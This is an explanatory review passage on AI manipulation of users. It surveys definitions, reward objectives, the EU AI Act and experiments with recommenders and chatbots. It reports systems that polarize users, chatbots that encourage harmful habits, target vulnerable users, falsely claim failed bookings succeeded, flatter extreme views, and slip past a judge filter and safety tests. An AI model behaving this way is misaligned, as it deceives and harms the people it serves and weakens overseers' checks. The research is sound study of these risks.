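Michael Klenk defines manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which someone uses a method of influence without regard for whether it reveals reasons to the other person. This describes the health app well, because its objective has no term for truth. But under this definition, the true warning would also be manipulative if the app picked it only because it scored best. A patient who gets complete and accurate information has little to complain about, so the definition seems better for identifying unsafe ways of choosing messages than for identifying bad messages.

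Some defenders of nudges argue that this kind of influence is unavoidable. A surgeon has to mention either a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate first, and the choice may affect whether the patient agrees to an operation. The encyclopedia answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a passenger who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, the app's designers have to choose some wording, but that doesn't justify choosing it to frighten users.

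### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and Chan's group identify four factors that a definition of manipulation might use and explain how researchers could measure each one, but they do not offer a single definition.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from the system's decisions through the things they affect to its reward. For example, if a path runs from a decision through a patient's fear to the reward, the system has an incentive to control that fear. An incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A language model may imitate manipulative passages in its training text without being rewarded for influencing people, and a system with an incentive may never learn to act on it. Some systems also need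 an incentive to influence people in order to be useful, such as a program that orders maths exercises to change what students believe.

A system has *intent* if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. This excludes accidents, such as an alarming message that an app sends once at random during training. Researchers can test for intent by changing the effects of a system's actions. If alarming messages stopped working and the app switched to flattery, its influence would look deliberate. Researchers have no agreed measure of intent, and many systems have no separate model of the world to inspect.

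*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. They classify influence that people notice and accept as persuasion, and influence that they notice but don't accept as coercion, so open manipulation, such as a guilt trip, would have to count as one or the other. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

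Under one definition of *harm*, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. By this standard, the exaggerated warning helps the average patient, raising the expected value from 2 to 9. It harms a patient with severe side effects who should have stopped but was too frightened to. To apply the standard to changes in people's preferences or beliefs, designers need to know how those would have developed without the system and which changes count as worse. Carroll and colleagues expect such judgements to be politically contentious.

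The last two factors can conflict, because a covert influence may do good. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) focuses on harm in the process of persuasion and ranks persuasive mechanisms by how harmful they are. Under a process-based test, a false statistic is objectionable even if every patient who believes it recovers. Reviewers can also apply such a test to a message before anyone knows its effects. The test works less well on the selective warning, because a reviewer who reads only the message will find nothing false in it. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone keeps a friend off a plane by mentioning real recent crashes.

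### When the AI can change its judge

Assistance games assume that what a person wants stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, θ is a person's whole cognitive state, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a in state s leads to a new state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′ with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value someone in cognitive state θ places on that step. The same step can therefore have several values, and the designer has to decide which one to use.

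In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his usual self. His usual self values being shown a conspiracy theory at −100, while the conspiracy theorist values it at 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, an AI that maximizes the sum of the values Bob assigns at each step will convert him, because the total over three steps is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

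The paper compares eight objectives and finds a problem with each:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converts Bob if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, applied to every step | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
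| Natural-shift reward | That of the person they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people develop better preferences than they would alone, and can still favour bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Favours clickbait, which pays at once and costs trust later |
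| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Requires designers to decide who is right, and can still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every possible one, each of which must rate the policy at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Judging by the person's initial preferences doesn't remove every reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would make him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He then dislikes his life and rates every further step at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

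Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, but a recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it ignores the trust lost later. With a longer horizon, the AI can account for that loss, but it can also gain reward from slow forms of influence. Carroll and colleagues prove that this happens in a simple case with two cognitive states and a change between them that only the AI can cause and that it cannot undo. If the person's average reward is higher after the change than it could ever be before, an AI that maximizes real-time reward will cause the change once its horizon is long enough.

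Nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether the influence is legitimate. If the AI gave Bob piano lessons that he hated at first and later loved, the rewards could be the same as in the conspiracy example, but many people would approve of the lessons.

ParetoUD is the most cautious attempt to allow good influence. It considers only policies that every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction. From these, it selects one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This protects people from being lied to only as far as their rewards include a dislike of it. In the health app example, suppose the calm version of the patient deducts 5 points for being lied to and the frightened version doesn't mind. The calm version rates the exaggerated warning at 9 − 5 = 4 and the true one at 5, while the frightened version rates them at 9 and 5.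 Both versions prefer either warning to silence, which is worth 2, but they disagree about which warning is better, so ParetoUD allows both if these are the only two warnings. It excludes the lie only if the calm version's deduction is above 7, and if the deduction is 4 or less, it excludes the truth instead.

### Removing the reward for changing people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt try to avoid deciding which preferences are good. They call part of the world *delicate*, such as a person's political beliefs, if designers would struggle to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence could easily damage it. A *path-specific objective* gives the system credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To score an action, the designer calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have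 under a default action.

In their example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path is worth 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Under a path-specific objective, the designer scores every action as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it is allowed to respond to changes in the delicate part but has no reason to cause them.

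The result for the health app depends on the default. If the designers treat the patient's beliefs and emotions as delicate and choose silence as the default, the app scores every warning as if adherence were still 0.60, because warnings affect adherence only through those beliefs and emotions. Every warning then has a value of 2, so the app gains nothing by exaggerating or by informing the patient. It also switches to the milder treatment, which is worth 4. If the default is the true warning instead, every option scores 5, and the app keeps recommending the full treatment. That is a better result, but the designers had to choose the honest message themselves, because the objective only stops the app from gaining by departing from the default.

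Making only fear delicate would not be enough, because the exaggerated warning also works by creating a false belief. The designers would need to give credit for true beliefs but not for false or misleading ones, so they would again face the problem of defining manipulation.

The method removes the reward for changing people, but the system may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender with ten types of users who became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, but did not stop it. Preferences drifted somewhat even under random recommendations. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. A recommender with no incentive to change a user's views can still radicalize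 them if the posts they find most interesting happen to have that effect.

Scoring also requires a simulation or strong assumptions, because experiments generally cannot isolate these effects when a decision has consequences over several steps. The default outcome comes from a response model, so an error in that model can lead the system to choose the wrong action.

### Preferences about preferences

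In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that methods like this treat welcome and unwelcome changes alike. The same objection applies to an earlier method by Carroll and others, which penalizes preference shifts that differ from those expected under random recommendations. Ashton and Franklin propose asking people about their *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them. People also have preferences about what is allowed to change them. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender predict how an item would change a user and ask permission before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers before they watch.

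This test allows influence that most of the others would discourage. A patient who knows they tend to give up could ask the app for blunt warnings with upsetting pictures, and the app would help them by providing these. Consent to exaggeration is more complicated, because a patient cannot approve a specific false statistic without learning that it is false. They could tell the app to say whatever works, but they would then have a reason to doubt everything it said, and adherence might fall.

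Meta-preferences can conflict with what people ask for later. Carroll and Foote's group describes Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction. Her meta-preference supports the original request if she still wishes she ate better, and the new one if she has changed her mind about health. But the assistant might have caused that change by soothing her worries. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could manipulate meta-preferences and then obtain real consent, and they don't know how easy this would be. Meta-preferences are usually more stable than ordinary preferences, but Ashton and Franklin note that a chronic illness can change them. This makes meta-preferences less reliable for a health app.

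In a 2023 paper, Carroll and Chan's group suggests asking people about a change both before and after it happens. Facebook could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later whether they approve of how their habits have changed. The company would have a financial reason to ignore some of the answers.

### Protecting people's power to choose

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid relying on what people currently want. Their AI tries to preserve people's ability to achieve many possible goals. If C is the probability that a person will achieve a particular goal, reduced for delay, their power in bits is

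I = log₂ Σ C²,

where the sum covers all the goals they might have. The exponent can be any number above 1, and Heitzig and Potham argue for 2. Someone who can achieve any one of eight goals with certainty has 3 bits of power. Squaring C makes two certain options worth more than several uncertain ones. The AI then combines the power of everyone affected over time, giving extra weight to those who have the least.

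This objective favours the true warning in the health app. Suppose a patient might want to finish the treatment or to stop because of side effects. With accurate information, they achieve either goal with a probability of 0.9, so their power is log₂(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 0.70 bits. The exaggerated warning raises the probability of success to 0.95 for patients who want to finish, but lowers it to 0.4 for those who want to stop, because it frightens many of them into continuing. Power falls to about 0.09 bits. Unlike the adherence objective, this one scores lower when a patient cannot act on a decision to stop.

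The AI still needs a response model, because C depends on how people with each goal would behave. In one of the paper's examples, the AI decides how many options to offer someone whose choices follow the Boltzmann formula. With an exponent of 2, the best number is about e^β − 1, where β is again the person's reliability, which gives about 6 options if β is 2 and 19 if β is 3. An AI that underestimates people's reliability will therefore withhold options they could have used well.

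The objective does not rule out deception either. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI might give people false beliefs about each other's behaviour when accurate beliefs would make them less able to achieve their goals. For example, people who share a fishery might avoid ruining it if each wrongly believed the others would retaliate against overfishing. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for differences between what people believe about others and what the AI's own model predicts. This would discourage this kind of lie but would not cover false beliefs about medicine.

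### Foreseeing, aiming and earning a reward

Foreseeing how someone will react is not enough to make an influence manipulative. For example, a doctor who gives a patient bad news knows that it will frighten them.

A system's reward matters because designers can inspect and change it. However, a reward for influencing people is only a warning sign of manipulation, since the maths program has one too.

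Aiming at an effect is closer to what people usually mean by manipulation. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under its definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve its goal. The patient's fear is then a side effect for the doctor, who gains nothing from it, but may be a means to the app's goal. Under another definition, proposed by Hal Ashton and discussed by Carroll and Chan's group, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. By that standard, the app intends the fear if the fear raises adherence, even if the app would have shown the same accurate warning anyway.

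The health app foresees higher adherence from each of its warnings, aims at it and earns a reward for it, so none of the three distinguishes one warning from another. The warnings differ in how they depend on the facts. The encyclopedia quotes Moti Gorin's view that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Designers can test for this by changing the facts given to the app and checking whether its message changes.

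Suppose that 3 in 100 patients relapse after stopping treatment, instead of 10. An honest app would give the lower figure, but one that chooses messages only for their effect on adherence could still claim that half relapse. The selective warning would pass this check, because its ratio would fall from 5 to 1.5. It would fail a second check, in which the side effects become severe and the app still doesn't mention them. This experiment needs no theory of what the software intends, but someone has to decide which facts matter to the patient, and it would not detect a guilt trip that used only accurate information.

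### The EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the system has "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The system must do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

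The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, authorities must assess each case individually, and the European Commission's guidelines of 4 February 2025 are not binding. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that those guidelines do not cover the new prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026 under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Breaches of Article 5 can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual global turnover (Pingen, 2025).

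The EU AI Act does not require regulators to show that a system aimed to distort behaviour, because the effect is enough. But the word "purposefully" still makes intent a problem when a system learns a technique that nobody asked for. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* proposes using incentives, intent and covertness to interpret the word. Under its reading, a system can act purposefully without reasoning as a human does, as long as its behaviour is systematic rather than accidental.

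The legal test is narrower than most of the philosophical ones because it requires significant harm. The exaggerated warning is deceptive and changes what patients decide, but if it leads them to finish a treatment that helps them, the ban probably does not apply. It could apply if the app kept frightening patients into continuing after dangerous side effects had appeared.

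## Systems trained on simulated users

A system that learns by trial and error needs many reactions, and collecting them from people can be slow, costly and unethical. Researchers therefore train recommenders and chatbots on simulated users. Because they design these users, they can check whether influencing them raises the system's reward and whether the system learns to do so. They can't learn how strongly real people would react, because they build an assumption about that into the simulator. Measuring it takes experiments with people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports such experiments, which measure how often a model tries to manipulate participants separately from how much it changes their beliefs and behaviour.

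### The recommender feedback loop

A recommender can change its users, because the posts it shows affect what they like, their tastes affect what they click, and their clicks become training data for the next version. Suppose someone clicks on 30% of sports posts and 32% of political ones. A recommender that picks whatever gets the most clicks will show them mostly politics. If familiarity makes them more interested, they may soon click on 40% of political posts, which makes the next version more likely to show them. The recommender can do this without planning, by following the latest clicks, which its earlier choices helped produce.

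The loop can also change who uses the service. If half the users click on 40% of political posts and the other half on 20%, the average click rate is 30%. If the less interested half leave, the average rises to 40%, although nobody's feed has improved.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learning algorithms begin to exploit changes they cause in their own input data. They call an incentive *hidden* if an algorithm would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. For example, a recommender may predict clicks better once its less predictable users have left. If training scores each prediction separately, the recommender does not learn to drive those users away, even though doing so would improve its later predictions.

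A change in the training procedure can reveal the incentive. In one of their tests, an algorithm repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next reward by 1. An algorithm designed to maximize only its present reward should therefore defect, and a basic learning algorithm almost always learned to. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate tended to score higher, so they spread, and large populations often ended up cooperating. Cooperation is harmless here, but it represents any action that gives up immediate reward to change the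 environment, such as making users more predictable. Hudson lists this kind of selection as one way steering could arise.

Selection isn't always necessary. Without it, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The algorithm usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated just after cooperating, when rewards were higher. It then attributed the higher rewards to its current move.

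The same paper simulates a news recommender. In the simulation, showing an article makes the user more interested in its topic, and users who like the top article become more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the user base faster. At equal accuracy, it caused larger shifts when accuracy was above about 60% and smaller ones below that. A test on a recommender with low accuracy could therefore be falsely reassuring. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shifts into the simulation, so the finding is only that the training method affected the size of the shifts.

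They also tried rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that any benefit from changing one copy went to a different learner. This mostly removed the problem in the simple tests but did not work in the news recommender.

### User tampering

A recommender that plans ahead has a more direct incentive to change its users' preferences. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) say that a recommender exploits *user tampering* when its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations could not change preferences.

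One simulated recommender shows each user 30 posts, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. In the simulation, seeing posts from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side. This effect is a simplification based on evidence that opposing views on social media can polarize people.

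To see why this rewards tampering, suppose each right-wing post raises the user's chance of clicking on later left-wing posts by 3 percentage points. Showing 30 left-wing posts gets 12 clicks on average. If the system shows 10 right-wing posts first, those get only 1 click, but the user then clicks on 70% of the 20 left-wing posts that follow, for a total of 15. If each right-wing post raised the chance by 1 point or less, the best plan would include none of them.

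The trained recommender followed a similar strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on, the second quarter showing mostly posts from the other side, and the rest showing posts the user now agreed with more strongly. It did the same to right-wing users, with the sides swapped, and to types of user absent from its training. It couldn't polarize centrists, so it mostly showed them what they already liked.

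A much simpler recommender got a similar number of clicks by choosing at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the tampering policy when a safer one got about as many clicks. The comparison is also encouraging, since a platform in this position would lose few clicks by using the simpler method.

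### Safe preference shifts

The researchers in both studies wrote the users' reactions by hand. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning these reactions from records of past use, so that a company could predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before deploying it.

The records show what each user saw and chose, but not what they wanted, so a neural network estimates each user's current preferences from their history. A fixed formula, a version of Boltzmann rationality, converts these preferences into the probability that the user will choose each item on offer. Training adjusts the network so that the choices users actually made get a high probability. To test a new recommender, the program estimates a user's preferences, lets the recommender choose what to show, simulates the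 user's choice, adds it to the history and repeats.

The researchers tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. These users gradually adopted preferences that were easier to satisfy given what they expected to be shown. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users toward those preferences. A recommender that maximized only immediate engagement shifted users somewhat toward one such set of preferences. A recommender trained to maximize engagement over the whole interaction shifted them toward it much more strongly.

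To decide which changes were acceptable, Carroll and colleagues defined *safe shifts*, which are changes in preferences that the designers trust not to be especially harmful. They used two baselines, the user's initial preferences and the "natural" preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations. If a user's choices are worth 8 by their current preferences but would be worth only 2 by a baseline, the gap of 6 counts against the recommender. The penalized recommenders maximized the sum of the values under current, initial and natural preferences, with equal weights. The results were as follows, with small differences in the totals due to rounding:

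| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users would have found what they chose almost worthless by their initial preferences. The penalty fixed this but reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%. The paper calls this reduction slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might disagree. The high total is also weak evidence that users were better off, because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize it.

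These figures come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would have to train on its learned model of users, and training that way worked nearly as well, with a true total of 15.52. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the total for the unpenalized long-horizon recommender, predicting 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. The error may have arisen because the unpenalized recommender moved users into states that were rare in the training data. If so, a learned model of users would be least reliable for the recommenders that change people most.

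Choosing a baseline is a value judgement. Using initial preferences treats all personal growth as suspect, even a new love of classical music. Random recommendations aren't neutral either, because their effect on people depends on what is on the platform. If most uploads are angry political videos, becoming angrier about politics counts as natural. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the preferences of a user who could see and consider all available content, and offer random recommendations as a rough substitute. They describe combining the baselines as hedging their bets, and they expect the method to penalize some harmless changes.

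Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them. The penalty gives the system an incentive to preserve preferences, so a recommender might avoid showing someone a good argument because it could change their mind.

### Chatbots trained for approval

A chatbot that learns from users' ratings has a similar incentive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Each round of training reinforced the conversations with the highest ratings and discouraged those with the lowest. The researchers used four settings with about 128,000 different opening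 prompts:

| Setting | What led to high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Help with bookings | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky action | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
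| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model showed almost none of it outside the advice setting. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The researchers then made only some users in the therapy setting vulnerable, meaning that they rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged their harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving the other users appropriate advice.

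A chatbot that can identify vulnerable users can learn to target them even if they are a small minority. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and rate encouragement at 9 and honest advice at 5, while everyone else rates encouragement at 2 and honest advice at 8. Honest advice for everyone earns an average rating of 7.94, and encouragement for everyone earns 2.14. Encouraging only the vulnerable users and giving everyone else honest advice earns 8.02. Training therefore favours targeting, but the average rises by only 0.08, so a developer who watched average ratings would see almost no change.

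The chatbot could easily identify vulnerable users in this experiment because it saw a profile suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on it. Williams and colleagues also tested less obvious clues, with half the users vulnerable. When the profiles differed only in favourite colour, the chatbot learned to target users who liked red. When the opening information was identical and the chatbot had to tell users apart through conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

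These tests don't show that a chatbot could identify members of a rare group from weak clues. With the ratings above, encouragement gets a higher expected rating only if the user is more than 60% likely to be vulnerable. If half of users are vulnerable, a clue slightly over 1.5 times as common among them as among other users is enough. If only 2% are, the clue must be about 74 times as common. Detailed profiles or memory of past conversations could provide such clues.

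Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the set-up was unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and risky actions led to higher ratings later in the conversation. They argue that the results still matter if even a small share of real users would reward harmful replies. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns but found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to unstable training.

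### What the mitigations did

Mixing standard safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which could make developers think the problem was solved. These tests, which measured flattery and toxic language, often missed the harm anyway. When only 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the trained chatbot's scores were no different from the original model's.

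Removing harmful conversations from the training data worked better, and often reduced harm. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each conversation. The researchers compared several sets of instructions for it, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

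In the therapy and political settings, the judge could identify the finished chatbot's replies as harmful, even though it had approved every conversation used to reinforce that behaviour. The borderline conversations that passed the filter were enough to teach the chatbot worse behaviour. Developers could therefore use the same judge to check the finished chatbot, provided they test it on the kinds of conversation used in training. The judge was less reliable in the booking and advice settings, where the manipulation was subtler.

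The researchers also asked a chatbot trained in the therapy setting to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a test of intent that relied on its stated reasons could miss the problem.

### Newer models and different rewards

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, repeated this kind of experiment with newer models in competitive settings. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and training reinforced whichever message most of a simulated audience preferred. The table shows how often another model flagged each problem before and after training, for a version of the method that also trained the models to predict the audience's comments:

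| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

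Nine of the ten rates rose, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, so optimizing for an audience does not always make a model less truthful.

El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This shows that some of what a model learns from simulated customers works on real ones. Misrepresentation had risen by only about a third of a percentage point, far too little to explain the preference, so the result is little evidence about deception. The models also wrote each message for the whole audience, so the experiment did not test whether they would target vulnerable people.

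Developers have also trained chatbots on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that training for "Love" reactions raised their rate by up to 28% in a live product. With the strongest optimization, the chatbot said a stylized "Bye!" in 2.8% of turns, up from 0.7%. This is harmless, but it shows that a chatbot trained on real reactions can also learn to exploit the reward.

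Some newer mitigations change what the reward measures instead of filtering the results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings given by simulated customers right after the conversation. The customers' satisfaction rose steadily, but the real value of their decisions fell until they would have been better off buying nothing. In one case, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant falsely said that two of the three models had it.

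The researchers then simulated what happened after the purchase and showed customers the result before they rated the assistant. Both satisfaction and real value rose, and the retrained assistant truthfully said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The method also improved both measures in a study with human participants. The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant promised, so raising false hopes no longer earns a better rating. It would not prevent an assistant from changing what people want, since a customer persuaded to want whatever is in stock would still be satisfied afterwards.

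*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with a penalty for leaving its listener with false beliefs. In one setting, a model playing a seller describes a house to a model playing a buyer, and another model estimates what the buyer believes after each message. Training with this penalty reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models.

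This approach can catch the selective warning in the health app example because it evaluates messages by the beliefs they create. But it requires developers to know the relevant facts and to estimate the listener's beliefs correctly. It would also miss a factually accurate guilt trip.

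## How assumed and simulated people differ from real ones

A system trained on simulated users learns how those users react, so its results with real people depend on how closely the simulated users match them. In 2026, several researchers measured this match by comparing people and language models in the same conversations.

### Simulated customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service requests for an airline or a shop. Normally a language model plays the customer and follows written instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same parts. The agent was GPT-5.2 in both cases.

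Each simulator's overall score, from 0 to 100, was the average of six parts. Four covered its conversation: its style, how it gave out information, how it handled uncertainty and questions, and how it reacted when things went wrong. The other two covered how closely the agent's success rate matched its rate with people, on tasks grouped by difficulty, and how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent matched people's ratings. For the conversational parts, the researchers measured features such as the share of polite messages. If the simulator's figure is M and the human figure is H, the score for that feature is

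100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

which is 100 when the two are equal. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48. Only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, which gives about 7.

Groups of people scored 92.7 overall when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more faithful. Simulators tended to write long, polite messages and give all their details at once. In one conversation where the agent looked up the wrong booking, the person just repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologized and suggested something else.

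Such customers make the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. With four models specially trained to imitate people, its success rate fell below 63.6%, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models were bad at following the task instructions.

When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as people, it overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. People also disagreed with the benchmark's automatic check, which tests only the final state of a database. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The 14-point gap in success rates therefore shows that simulators inflate the benchmark's score,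 but it doesn't measure how much they would overstate customers' satisfaction.

The researchers told one simulator, GPT-5-mini, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Reacting to the wrong things

Most of this score compares averages, so a simulator could do well on it and still react to the wrong things. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) looked at real chatbot conversations in which the chatbot had challenged or endorsed an opinion the user had stated. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on the language model GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

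The simulator reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot challenged it, the simulator pushed back 21% of the time if another model judged the chatbot's position correct and 49% of the time if not. Real users pushed back 19% and 24% of the time. The simulator sometimes disagreed even when the chatbot endorsed the opinion the simulator was supposed to hold.

A simulator that pushed back 14% of the time, whatever the chatbot said, would match the real users' average almost exactly. But a chatbot trained on it could not learn from it that people mind being contradicted. When Huang showed GPT-6 Luna examples of real replies, its average pushback rate moved closer to the human one, but the rate still barely differed between challenges and endorsements. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back much more after challenges than after endorsements, as people do, but it pushed back more than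 twice as often as people in both cases. Language models assigned all the labels in this study, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The people in the τ-bench study were also playing a part, and could not decide that they no longer wanted the flight. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a simulator the conversation up to a certain point and compared its next message with the customer's.

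The simulator was accurate for customers who eventually paid. When it played those who didn't, it showed resistance in 13.5% of messages and seemed to be considering the purchase in 40.1%. The real figures were 25.1% and 21.9%. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest made it less eager on average, but too reluctant when it played people who did buy.

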